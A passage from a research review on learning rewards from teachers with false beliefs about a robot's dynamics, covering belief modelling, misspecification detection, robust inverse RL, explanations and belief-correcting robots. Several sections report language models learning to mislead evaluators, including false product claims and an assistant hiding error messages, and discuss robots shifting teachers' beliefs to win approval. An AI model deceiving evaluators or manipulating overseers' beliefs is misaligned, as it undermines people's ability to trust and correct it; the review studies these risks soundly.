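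Lang and Forré's example of covering uses a hand and a button on a 2 by 2 grid, which the teacher sees only from below. The teacher doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored. A learner that treats every position separately can't work out the reward from the feedback, because some different positions look the same from below. If the learner assumes that rotated and mirrored scenes have the same reward, the ambiguity disappears.

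For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activations of a large AI model. One copy of the model would read everything that happened, and another would stand in for the teacher. The learner would find reward weights that predict the teacher's feedback from the stand-in's activations, then apply the same weights to the activations of the copy that read everything.

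The difficulty is making the stand-in believe what the teacher believes. If the teacher only lacks information, showing the stand-in what the teacher saw may be enough. If the teacher also lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can give the answers a mistaken person would give while its activations still represent the truth, and an earlier version may have different blind spots from the teacher's.

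The proposal is untested. The theorem also requires the substitute to cover the true model exactly, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work.

### What happens with language models

Both kinds of misjudgement could easily arise with language models. For example, a teacher might compare a coding assistant's plan to rewrite a whole program with its plan to patch it. As with the cliff road, the rewrite is better only if the assistant can finish it. But Dandekar and colleagues didn't test language models, and most of the experimental evidence is about teachers who are wrong about the facts.

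A language model's own words may give the teacher a false belief about what it did. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the full details of the products. A language model also simulated the shoppers and judges used in training. When the judges rated the advice straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One model told a customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. When the judges saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, both satisfaction and real value rose. A separate study with people also favoured the models trained this way.

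These results show how training can create the false beliefs that undermine it. A shopper's belief about a television depends on what the assistant has learned to say, whereas a teacher's fear of edges doesn't normally depend on which reward function the learner considers. A model of the human's beliefs that was accurate at the start of training could therefore be wrong by the end, because the assistant's learning has changed those beliefs.

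The best-known experiment with human evaluators is less conclusive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check answers about a long story or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but afterwards people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs.

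The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) traces much of this to faults in the training set-up. The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, wasn't given the story. The models therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could score well mainly by sounding convincing. When the critics used the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the study with people. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

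Theory suggests that better training alone won't remove the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn. It proves that any "robustly capable" agent will then learn to predict the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting the truth. The same may happen if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them in some other situation. Lang and Forré's approach could avoid this only by adding information that isn't in the feedback, namely which judgements rest on a false belief.

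A simpler way to add such information is to describe how reliable the feedback is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach such a description to every training example. When the model is in use, they tell it that a highly reliable monitor is checking its work. In tests, the model behaved better than after ordinary training, both when the feedback rewarded bias and when it rewarded agreeing with the user. The designer has to know when the feedback is unreliable, but not what the teacher believed.

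## Can the robot notice the mismatch or limit its damage without modelling beliefs?

A designer often has no practical way to find out what a teacher believes. The robot might still avoid the worst errors if it learned less from feedback it couldn't explain, or if it behaved in a way that works reasonably well whether or not the teacher is right. Researchers developed both ideas mainly for other kinds of mismatch, so it is unclear how well they protect against false beliefs about dynamics.

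### Learning less from puzzling feedback

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot's reward function has a feature for the distance to the table but none for the distance to people. The push happens to move the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that the person wants the arm near the table. The paper's learner first checks whether any reward function it can represent makes the push reasonable.

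It does this with $\beta$, the measure of how reliably the teacher picks the best option. Most learners fix $\beta$ in advance, but this one infers it together with the reward weights $\theta$. After a push $u$, the updated belief is

$$b'(\theta,\beta) \;\propto\; P(u \mid \theta,\beta)\; b(\theta,\beta)$$

If some $\theta$ explains the push well, the learner puts most of its probability on that $\theta$ and a high $\beta$. If none does, it spreads its probability over all the candidates, with $\beta$ near zero. At $\beta = 0$ the model treats the push as random, so every reward function predicts it equally well and the learner keeps the beliefs it started with. The length of $\theta$ is fixed at one, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions.

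This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so the robot takes a shortcut:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and works out the features of the new path, such as its height above the table.
2. It finds $u^*$, the smallest push that would have produced the same features.
3. It estimates $\beta$ from the wasted effort:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

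4. It turns $\hat\beta$ into a confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, that the push was about a feature it knows. For this it uses earlier pushes from people whose aims the researchers knew.
5. It changes its weights by an amount proportional to $q$.

$k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. If a push has a squared size of 10 and a squared size of 9 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If 1 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.39, and the robot learns much less.

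### Trying it on a robot arm

In the user study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high above the table or at the wrong angle. They watched the desired motion, then pushed the arm towards it. The robot had a feature for the problem in only half the tasks. Each person taught both the new learner and an ordinary one with a fixed $\beta$.

When the feature was missing, the new learner's motion was significantly closer to the desired one ($p = 0.001$). When the robot had the feature, the two learners performed about equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method ($p = 0.0046$), but they didn't rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push it can't explain doesn't help the robot learn what the person wanted. The test conditions also favoured the new method, since the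 researchers had calibrated step 4 on the same arm and the same kinds of correction.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later extended the idea to demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm past a laptop. When the robot had a feature for the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave it high confidence in the right reward. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence in every reward was low.

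The method also gave a false alarm. People who had to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the best path under the robot's reward function moved it down to the table at once. A single demonstration therefore looked irrational even though the robot had the right feature. The method clearly identified the right reward only when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

### False beliefs that raise no alarm

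Neither study gave anyone a false belief about the robot, and Bobu and colleagues assume that the person and the robot act on the same dynamical system. The method should still react to a false belief that makes the teacher's behaviour look irrational under every reward function. Suppose someone pushes the arm's elbow sideways, wrongly believing that this lowers the hand. The push wastes effort, so $\hat\beta$ is low and the robot mostly ignores the push.

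But suppose the person wrongly thinks the arm drops cups when it carries them high, and so pushes it straight down. The push is efficient, so the robot confidently learns that people like low paths. It misses the mistake because it checks only how efficiently the person pushed for the path they wanted, and the false belief changed which path that was.

The fearful teacher at the safe edge has the same effect. The table shows what a learner with the true dynamics infers from this teacher's choices on the edge map and in the building without edges. It assumes that $\theta$ has length one and that both maps supply equal amounts of data.

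| Data | Reward features | Best explanation | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | Detours | The teacher likes detours | 2.67 |
| Building without edges | Detours | The teacher dislikes detours | 4.00 |
| Both maps | Detours | The teacher chooses almost at random | 0.09 |
| Both maps | Detours and edges | The teacher dislikes both | 7.77 |

The robot can't notice the mismatch from the edge map alone. It notices only when the two maps conflict, and adding a feature for edges hides the mismatch again. The robot would then need a third map to detect it. Suppose a third map replaces the hole with a shallow ditch worth 4. The teacher values the edge at 8 and the detour at 6, and takes the edge 88% of the time. A learner that has attributed the teacher's caution to a dislike of edges expects the teacher to do so only 6.5% of the time.

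Bobu and colleagues found a similar blind spot with real people. From a different starting position, some of the demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop mattered most. Other people's paths ignored the laptop, so the robot's confidence fell when it combined all 12. Combining demonstrations from different people may help less with false beliefs, because people often share them. For instance, most players of a lunar-landing game seem to underestimate gravity, so their flights would all support the same wrong reward.

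Bobu (2020) calls this the method's greatest drawback in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, a short summary of this work, and expects it to get worse with more expressive models, which nearly always contain some explanation for the input. More varied input makes it less likely that one wrong reward explains everything, but how much variety is enough is an open question. When the robot does detect a problem, it can stop and ask for help, but it doesn't know whether to ask about a missing feature, a false belief or carelessness.

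### Playing against an adversary

Robust methods choose behaviour that should work under a range of possible mismatches, without first detecting one. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose expert acts under dynamics that really do differ from the learner's, such as a driver demonstrating in another model of car. The learner sees only how often the expert visits each state, and it looks for a policy that matches those frequencies under its own dynamics.

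Call the expert's dynamics $T_E$ and the learner's $T$. The paper compares the policy $\pi_2$ learned from this expert with the policy $\pi_1$ the learner would have got from an expert working under $T$. The difference in value is at most

$$\big|V(\pi_1) - V(\pi_2)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T, T_E)$$

where $d$ is the largest total difference between the outcome probabilities of any one action. If an action's chance of success differs by five percentage points, $d = 0.1$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot then loses at most 9, when the worst conceivable loss is 20. The limit stops being informative once the difference exceeds about 11 percentage points. It is compatible with the proof by Skalse and Abate that the learned reward has no such guarantee, because it covers only the robot's behaviour in the place where it learned.

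A simple example shows where the loss comes from. A robot can press button A, which takes it to a room with a reward of 1 per step, or button B, which takes it to a room with a reward of −1 per step, and it then stays in that room. The expert always presses A, but the expert's A button is faulty and leads to the bad room one time in ten. The learner's A button always works, so to match the expert's visits, the learner has to press B on purpose one time in ten. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this loses it 1.8 of a possible 9 in discounted reward. Viano and colleagues use this example to argue that their bound is tight. The loss does grow in proportion to $d$, but the bound allows a loss of 18, ten times the actual loss.

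Their remedy is to train the learner in a game against an adversary. At each step the adversary takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ and makes the worst available move. The learner repeats three operations:

1. For the current guess at the reward, it finds the best policy for itself and the most damaging one for the adversary.
2. It works out how often the two of them together would visit each state.
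3. It raises the reward of states the expert visits more often than they do, and lowers the reward of states the expert visits less often.

The robot then uses its own half of the solution, without the adversary. In the button example, an adversary with a 10% chance of taking control accounts for every visit to the bad room, so the robot no longer has to press B to match the expert, and the loss disappears.

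### The price of caution

Viano and colleagues tested the game in five grid environments. Up to 20% of the expert's moves and up to 10% of the learner's were random. The ordinary method got worse as the expert's dynamics differed more from the learner's, while the robust method often performed nearly as well as a robot that knew the true reward. When the expert's moves were nearly free of noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it guarded against a problem that hardly existed.

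These comparisons use the best of four settings of $\alpha$, but a designer wouldn't know in advance which one is best. If the adversary is too weak, the losses grow as they do without one. If it is too strong, the robot becomes overcautious, although this did less harm in the tests. The paper suggests setting $1-\alpha$ to half the estimated distance between the two dynamics. For a mistaken teacher, the designer would need to estimate roughly how wrong the teacher is, without having to know what the teacher is wrong about.

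The general guarantee is also weaker than the experimental results. The robust method's bound on lost value grows by $2(1-\alpha)R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a 10% adversary and the same rewards and discount factor as before, this adds 20, which equals the maximum possible loss.

### When a mistaken teacher counts as an expert elsewhere

The expert in this theory acts under different dynamics from the robot's, whereas a mistaken teacher acts under the robot's own dynamics but believes they are different. Both produce the same data if the teacher is wrong only about things that their choices avoid. For example, a teacher who wrongly fears that a safe edge is slippery, and always picks the route that seems best, never uses that edge. An expert whose edge really was slippery wouldn't use it either, so the learner would see the same visits. The data also match if the teacher draws the path they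 expect the robot to take, because the drawing follows the dynamics they believe in.

The learner can tell an overconfident teacher from an expert with safe edges by watching what happens to the robot. When an overconfident teacher sends the robot along a slippery edge, the learner sees it fall one time in three, whereas it would never fall if the edges were safe.

A learner that matches the visits of a teacher steering the real robot gets the same results as the teacher, so its loss equals the loss from the teacher's mistakes. This loss is at most twice the bound above, because the false belief can make the best plan look worse than it is by up to that bound and make the teacher's chosen plan look better than it is by up to the same amount. For an error of five percentage points, the limit is 18 out of 20.

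The adversary doesn't help with the fearful teacher. It lets the learner treat an expert's failures as accidents, but this teacher's problem is unnecessary caution. The learner still tries to match the teacher's visits, which never include the edge. If anything, an adversary that might push the robot into the hole gives it another reason to stay away from the edge.

### Which wrong assumption is safer?

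A designer who can't avoid being wrong about the teacher would benefit from knowing which mistakes do the least harm. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions about how people choose demonstrations. A literal person tries to do the task well, while a pedagogic person chooses an informative demonstration.

Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a pedagogic person will deliberately walk on it to show this, but a literal person, who is only trying to get somewhere, is equally likely to use the pavement. A robot that expects teaching will treat a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden, which is much too strong a conclusion if the person is literal. A robot that expects literal behaviour will learn too little from a pedagogic person.

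Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never worse than the first. Let $U$ be the shared payoff, with the person listed before the robot:

$$U(\text{ped.},\text{ped.}) \ge U(\text{ped.},\text{lit.}) \ge U(\text{lit.},\text{lit.}) \ge U(\text{lit.},\text{ped.})$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.

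They then used demonstrations from 60 people on grids where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were simply doing the task. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were supposed to be teaching. In a simulation with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result.

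Like the maze experiments by Shah and colleagues, the paper also shows that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring rewards. In a small numerical example, one model makes the recorded behaviour four times as probable as another does, but gives the true rewards a lower joint probability (0.125 against 0.148).

The assumption that the teacher understands the robot is simpler, but not necessarily safer. The proof doesn't guarantee that it is safer, because it requires the more complicated teacher to do at least as well as the simple one with the simple robot, and a mistaken teacher generally does worse. The edge example shows that neither assumption is always safer. The detour's true value is −4. A learner that wrongly assumes the teacher knows the edge is safe values it at +2.67, and one that wrongly assumes the teacher fears a one-in-three chance of a slip values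 it at −10.67, so both are wrong by 6.67.

In the building without edges, only the first learner's robot prefers the longer route. At an edge that really is slippery one time in three, the detour is the better choice, but the second learner's robot, unlike the first's, walks along the edge. Which assumption is safer therefore depends on where the robot will work.

### Options the teacher never considered

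A robot can also be wrong about which options the teacher was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

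The researchers simulated this on four grids with lava, using 24 cases for each kind of error. Regret here is how much less true reward the robot earns than one that knows the right options, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Could the teacher choose the best option? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the teacher's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the teacher's, plus others | −0.04 |
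| Yes | Some of the teacher's, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the teacher's, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the teacher's, plus others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the high average in the last row comes from a few cases with large regret, the worst being 24.7. These cases can happen when the teacher picks the best of some bad options and the robot compares that choice only with better ones. In one example, the teacher chose the path with slightly less lava. In the robot's set, that path was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the teacher wanted a long path through lava.

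Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the last row less likely. This gives limited protection against false beliefs. An owner who thinks a robot vacuum cleaner can't cross a hardwood floor never considers sending it across, so the best option may be missing from the owner's set. Most learners from demonstrations already assume that every possible path was open to the owner. If the best one was missing, they are in the fourth row, where the mismatch still does some harm. The scheme also can't represent the teacher at the edge, who considers the edge but misjudges the odds.

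### Robots that ask about what they were not taught

Two papers from 2026 present methods for identifying which part of the reward needs attention, rather than only detecting that something is wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* does this using variation between demonstrations. If someone always keeps a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at a different distance each time, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot compares the variation in each feature with that of simulated demonstrators who do or don't attend to the feature. It then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations.

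In a test with 12 people and a real arm, the learned reward improved after these requests and got slightly worse after requests with no explanation. The differences were no longer significant when the learner gave extra weight to the neglected feature in every condition, so much of the benefit depended on how the learner weighted the new demonstrations.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) avoids the extra demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the person which of two paths they prefer, choosing the pairs it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In simulation, this recovered 13% more reward on average than the standard method after five questions, and up to 30.8% more. In a study with 12 people, starting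 from this revised estimate and explaining to people what to look at each improved the learned reward, and combining the two improved it further.

Neither paper tested anyone with a false belief about the robot's dynamics. Both studies also gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so they tested the requests and questions but not whether the robot could find the gap by itself.

A false belief would probably mislead the diagnosis, because it makes the teacher's behaviour consistent. The fearful teacher takes the detour 93.5% of the time, so this choice varies little between demonstrations (a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss). A robot that looks for variation would treat detours as well taught, keep its wrong conclusion about them, and ask about something else. A question about the building without edges could expose the error, but neither method looks for places where the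 teacher's choices might conflict.

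## Can the teacher's beliefs be corrected instead?

The remedies so far leave the teacher's false belief in place. Correcting that belief might be simpler, because the learner would then be right to assume that the teacher understands the robot. A designer can tell the teacher how the robot works, show them what it does, or have the robot choose actions that teach them. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, points out that people draw conclusions about robots anyway, and that a robot's actions affect whether those conclusions are correct.

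### The shortest useful explanation

A full description of a robot would be too long for most people to absorb. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) looks for the smallest correction to a person's beliefs about the robot that makes its plan look sensible. In their example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck in its arm, drive and put the block down, and thinks tucking in the arm was a waste of time.

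The method treats the robot's model and the person's model as lists of facts about what each action requires, changes and costs. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's list, each of which makes it agree with the robot's. Call the corrected model $\hat M$ and the robot's cheapest plan $\pi^*$. The explanation is complete if

$$C(\pi^*, \hat M) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, \hat M)$$

where $C$ is the cost of a plan. Someone who accepts the corrections can then think of no cheaper plan than the robot's. A search program looks for the smallest set of corrections that passes this test. For Fetch, one fact is enough: driving requires a tucked arm.

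In two of the three standard planning problems that Chakraborti and colleagues tried, the simulated person was wrong about ten facts, and correcting one to three of them was enough. In the third, the person was wrong about five facts, and the explanation had to correct four or all five. On one problem, finding which facts to correct took 18 seconds when the person's model differed from the robot's in three facts and nearly two hours when it differed in ten. The method also assumes that the robot knows what the person believes and that the person can plan as well as the computer.

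A short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose Fetch's owner knows that driving requires a tucked arm and then learns that it also requires a lowered torso. If they don't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, the plan will look wrong to them again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a "minimally monotonic" explanation, which is the shortest one that no further correct fact can overturn. For Fetch, this explanation is that tucking in the arm lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso.

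Even this may not be enough for reward learning. The explanation only has to make one plan acceptable, but reward learning requires the teacher to be right about everything that affects their feedback. In the edge example, a teacher whose estimate of the chance of a slip falls from 33% to 19% will approve of the robot's plan, but a learner that assumes matched dynamics will still estimate the detour at −0.2 instead of −4.

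### Acting as the teacher expects

A robot can avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects, which researchers call explicable behaviour. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) learned from examples which tasks people think a robot's actions serve, and used this to score how understandable a new plan would be.

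Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), extended the idea to robots that move continuously and whose actions have uncertain results. Their robot maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_A(\tau)\,\|\,p_H(\tau)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a reward function that the designer supplies, $p_A$ gives the probability of each trajectory the robot might produce, and $p_H$ gives the probabilities the person expects. A larger $\lambda$ makes the robot give up more reward to meet those expectations. The method estimates the expectations from people's judgments about which of two clips is more expected. It fits a single score that combines the dynamics the person believes in with the policy they have in mind. The robot can then act as expected without separating the person's beliefs from their preferences, but a designer can't tell from the score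 what the person has misunderstood.

In one simulation, the person thought the robot would slip on ice but cross sand easily, when it was actually good on ice. If the sand would have trapped the robot, it took the icy route despite the person's expectations. If the sand would only have lowered its return, the robot crossed it as the person expected, and earned 92.4 on average instead of the 93.3 it could have earned by ignoring those expectations.

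Gong and Zhang also tested a simulated car on a sleety road, where 12 of 14 people wrongly expected braking to slow it effectively. When the car in front slowed suddenly, the explicable car braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated this 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.0 for a car that changed lanes at once, which was the most efficient response, and 5.9 for one that braked and dangerously stayed in its lane. The explicable car was safe, but part of its popularity may have come from acting as though the brakes worked well.

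The method assumes that watching the robot doesn't easily change the person's false belief. Gong and Zhang consider this reasonable for deep-seated biases. But explicable behaviour may itself sustain other false beliefs, because the person sees little to contradict them.

### What each approach costs

A robot can also explain a little and compromise a little. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have it choose the plan and explanation that minimise

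$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\,\big(C(\pi) - C(\pi^*)\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of facts the robot has to explain, the bracket is the extra cost of the plan, and $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between them. They tested this with 27 people who judged a rescue robot's routes on an out-of-date map. The robot's best routes cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections to the map. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and routes that matched people's expectations cost 16 and needed none. Even then, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

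In the edge example, the robot has one fact to explain and the detour lowers its reward by 4, so it should explain if $\alpha$ is above 0.25. But this formula covers only one trip and leaves out the effect on the learned reward. Suppose the teacher watches ten trips and then gives feedback. At first, they think there is a 90% chance that the robot slips one time in three and a 10% chance that it never slips, so they expect a slip 30% of the time. The learner assumes the teacher knows the edge is safe.

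| What the robot does | Reward lost over ten trips | Chance of a slip the teacher then expects | Learned worth of the detour (really −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the detour, as expected | 40 | 30% | +2.0 |
| Explains that the edge is safe, and the teacher believes it | None, but the teacher has to take in the explanation | 0% | −4.0 |
| Explains, but the teacher is still 45% sure that it slips | The same | 15% | −1.0 |
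| Walks along the edge | 0 | 4.5% | −3.1 |

Acting as the teacher expects sacrifices the most here and leaves the learner with a preference the teacher doesn't have. Walking along the edge looks easy because the edge is safe and this teacher allows it. A more cautious teacher might stop the robot before it got there. If the teacher wrongly believed the edge was safe, the robot would have to fall to show them otherwise. When the danger is real, an explanation or a recording of an earlier fall is a less harmful way to correct the teacher.

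### Actions chosen to teach

The robot in the table walks along the edge in its usual way. It might teach faster if it chose its actions for their effect on the teacher. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, built a robot that does this by predicting how a person's beliefs change with experience:

$$\theta_H^{t+1} = f\big(\theta_H^0,\; x^{0:t+1},\; u_H^{0:t}\big)$$

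The vector $\theta_H$ describes what the person believes, such as how strongly a robot arm responds to a command. The states so far are $x$, and the person's commands are $u_H$. Tian and colleagues learn $f$ from recordings of beginners instead of assuming that people learn by a particular rule. They train a neural network to find an $f$ under which each command was sensible given what the beginner believed at that moment. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate the robot's dynamics as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's best command.

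The robot then plans with the person's beliefs as part of the state of the world. Its reward at each step is

$$-\|\theta_H - \theta^*\|^2 - \|u - u_H\|^2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the truth about the robot, and $u$ is the command the arm carries out, an equal mixture of the person's command and the robot's. The first term penalises false beliefs and the second penalises interference, so the robot interferes only when it predicts that the person will learn enough from it.

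In simulations with a lunar lander and a robot arm, this corrected people's beliefs much faster than leaving them to practise alone. In three of the four combinations of task and learner, the robot stopped interfering once the person's belief was accurate enough. In the fourth, it never stopped, because the simulated person ignored any evidence below a certain strength. As their belief approached the truth, the remaining surprises became too small to teach them anything, and the robot kept interfering to correct a small error that its reward still penalised. A designer could prevent this by tolerating small errors or limiting the total interference.

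Tian and colleagues then tested the method on ten people, using a model of human learning fitted to twelve others. Participants pointed a finger at a webcam to steer a real arm around four targets, while software made the arm drift in one direction. The robot taught each person with one direction of drift, and each person practised alone with another. It taught by exaggerating the drift at first, so that people would correct for it sooner. Participants' commands were closer to the best ones with teaching than with practice alone ($p = 0.001$).

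Participants didn't feel that they performed better with teaching ($p = 0.689$) or understood the arm's physics better ($p = 0.299$). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference. It is also possible that people learned to compensate for the drift without forming a belief they could use elsewhere. Someone who steers well may still misjudge a path drawn on a screen, just as people in the pendulum experiments caught a ball better than they drew its path. Tian and colleagues didn't collect ratings or learn a reward, so their study doesn't show whether this kind of teaching would improve reward learning.

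### Briefing the people who give feedback

Dandekar and colleagues recommend a simpler practice for RLHF, which is to tell people about the system's known limitations before they compare examples of its behaviour. For example, people could be told that a car has an unusually limited turning radius. They warn that this works only if people have the expertise to understand the information.

Telling people about one feature can also change their feedback on the others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, participants who learned that the robot was uncertain about the distance to a laptop varied that distance much more in their demonstrations (a standard deviation of 0.137, up from 0.062). They also became less consistent about other features, such as the angle of the coffee cup, which a learner could easily misread as not caring whether the coffee spills.

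The other practice is to alternate between labelling and training, and to show people recordings of the current system before each round of labelling. The only step this adds to ordinary training is running and recording the system. The main evidence for it is the study in which videos of good and bad driving changed people's preferences, but the study doesn't show that such videos make feedback more accurate.

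Dandekar and colleagues also say that what matters is how well the system will perform after training, but the recordings show how well it performs now. People who see a half-trained car swerve may reject the quick road along the cliff, even if further training would make the car good enough to use it. Showing recordings from several stages of training might help people judge how fast the car is improving.

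### A robot that gains from a false belief

The main objection to correcting beliefs is that a robot that can correct them can also shift them in its own favour. Another simulation by Tian and colleagues shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. A person steered an arm to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one had room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object into the right tray with little interference, and the reward didn't depend on the person's beliefs. The robot still pushed hard at the start, because changing the person's mind early reduced the need to interfere later.

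That influence was helpful because the robot knew which tray had room. Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that "the robot knows best," but this assumption fails when the robot is still learning what its teacher wants. If the robot's reward depends on the teacher's approval, changing the teacher's beliefs may be easier than behaving better.

The simulation also treats the person as having changed their goal. As Tian and colleagues partly acknowledge, the person may have wanted a tray with room all along and only found out which one it was. A learner that made the same simplification would record the teacher's new knowledge as a new preference.

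Chakraborti and colleagues require every explanation to agree with the robot's own model, and they note that without this rule a planner could deceive people. The rule prevents deliberate lies, but the robot can still mislead people if its model is wrong. For example, a robot that wrongly classed a slippery edge as safe would talk its teacher out of a justified fear. When the teacher and the robot disagree, the designer should first check which of them is right.

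Dandekar and colleagues propose a test for whether a demonstration corrects people's beliefs or manipulates them. The recordings must be representative and unfiltered, so hiding the system's failures would count as manipulation. This is a good minimum standard because it rules out the most obvious trick and an outsider could check it against the system's logs. But recordings that pass can still leave people with false beliefs.

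If a robot has learned the fearful teacher's habits and takes the detour 93.5% of the time, there is a 26% chance that 20 randomly chosen recordings never show the edge. Seeing one safe crossing would only lower the teacher's confidence that the robot slips, from 90% to 86%. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a robot fails one time in a thousand, 20 randomly chosen recordings have a 98% chance of showing no failure. Even unfiltered recordings will be misleading if training has already taught the system to look good, as it did with the software assistant that hid its error messages.

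Conversely, the exaggerated drift in Tian and colleagues' experiment would fail the test, although it helped people steer. The designer would therefore do better to check teachers' resulting beliefs as well as the recordings. The designer could ask teachers to predict what the robot will do in situations the designer chooses, including ones the robot normally avoids, and compare their answers with what the robot does.

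### Feedback from before and after a correction

Some beliefs barely respond to evidence, but the designer can instead infer them and account for them. Other beliefs change at once. In an example from *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021), someone who sees a robot fly for the first time will expect it to fly whenever that would be useful.

When the teacher's belief changes during teaching, the same feedback can mean different things early and late. The teacher in the table at first expects the robot to slip on 30% of crossings and chooses the detour 88% of the time. After ten safe crossings, they expect a slip on 4.5% of crossings and choose the detour only 4% of the time. If a learner pools equal amounts of early and late feedback, the detour is chosen 46% of the time in the combined data. The learner then estimates the detour's value at −0.15,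 as if the teacher hardly cared which way the robot went. A designer could avoid this by discarding the early feedback or asking the same questions again after the correction.

The early feedback is more useful if the learner knows what the teacher believed at each stage. Let $w$ be the worth of the detour and $G$ the difference in worth between the goal and the hole. The early and late choices then give two equations:

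$$w + 0.30\,G = 2.0 \qquad\qquad w + 0.045\,G = -3.1$$

The solution is $G = 20$ and $w = -4$, both correct, so the learner has now also learned how bad the hole is. To do this, it needs accurate estimates of the teacher's beliefs, which a designer could get by asking the teacher about them before and after the correction. It also has to assume that the teacher's preferences didn't change in between.

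*Teaching is a Process* (2026) warns that people also adapt their teaching to an imperfect robot, especially in the later stages, so late feedback doesn't simply reflect how they would naturally teach. A robot can try to track this by modelling what the teacher thinks it has learned. In the user study for *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people found the feedback from such a robot more useful than feedback from one without this model. The evidence that they needed fewer teaching actions was weak. The difference between these two robots was significant ($p < 0.044$), but the overall comparison of all three robots in the study was not ($p < 0.082$).
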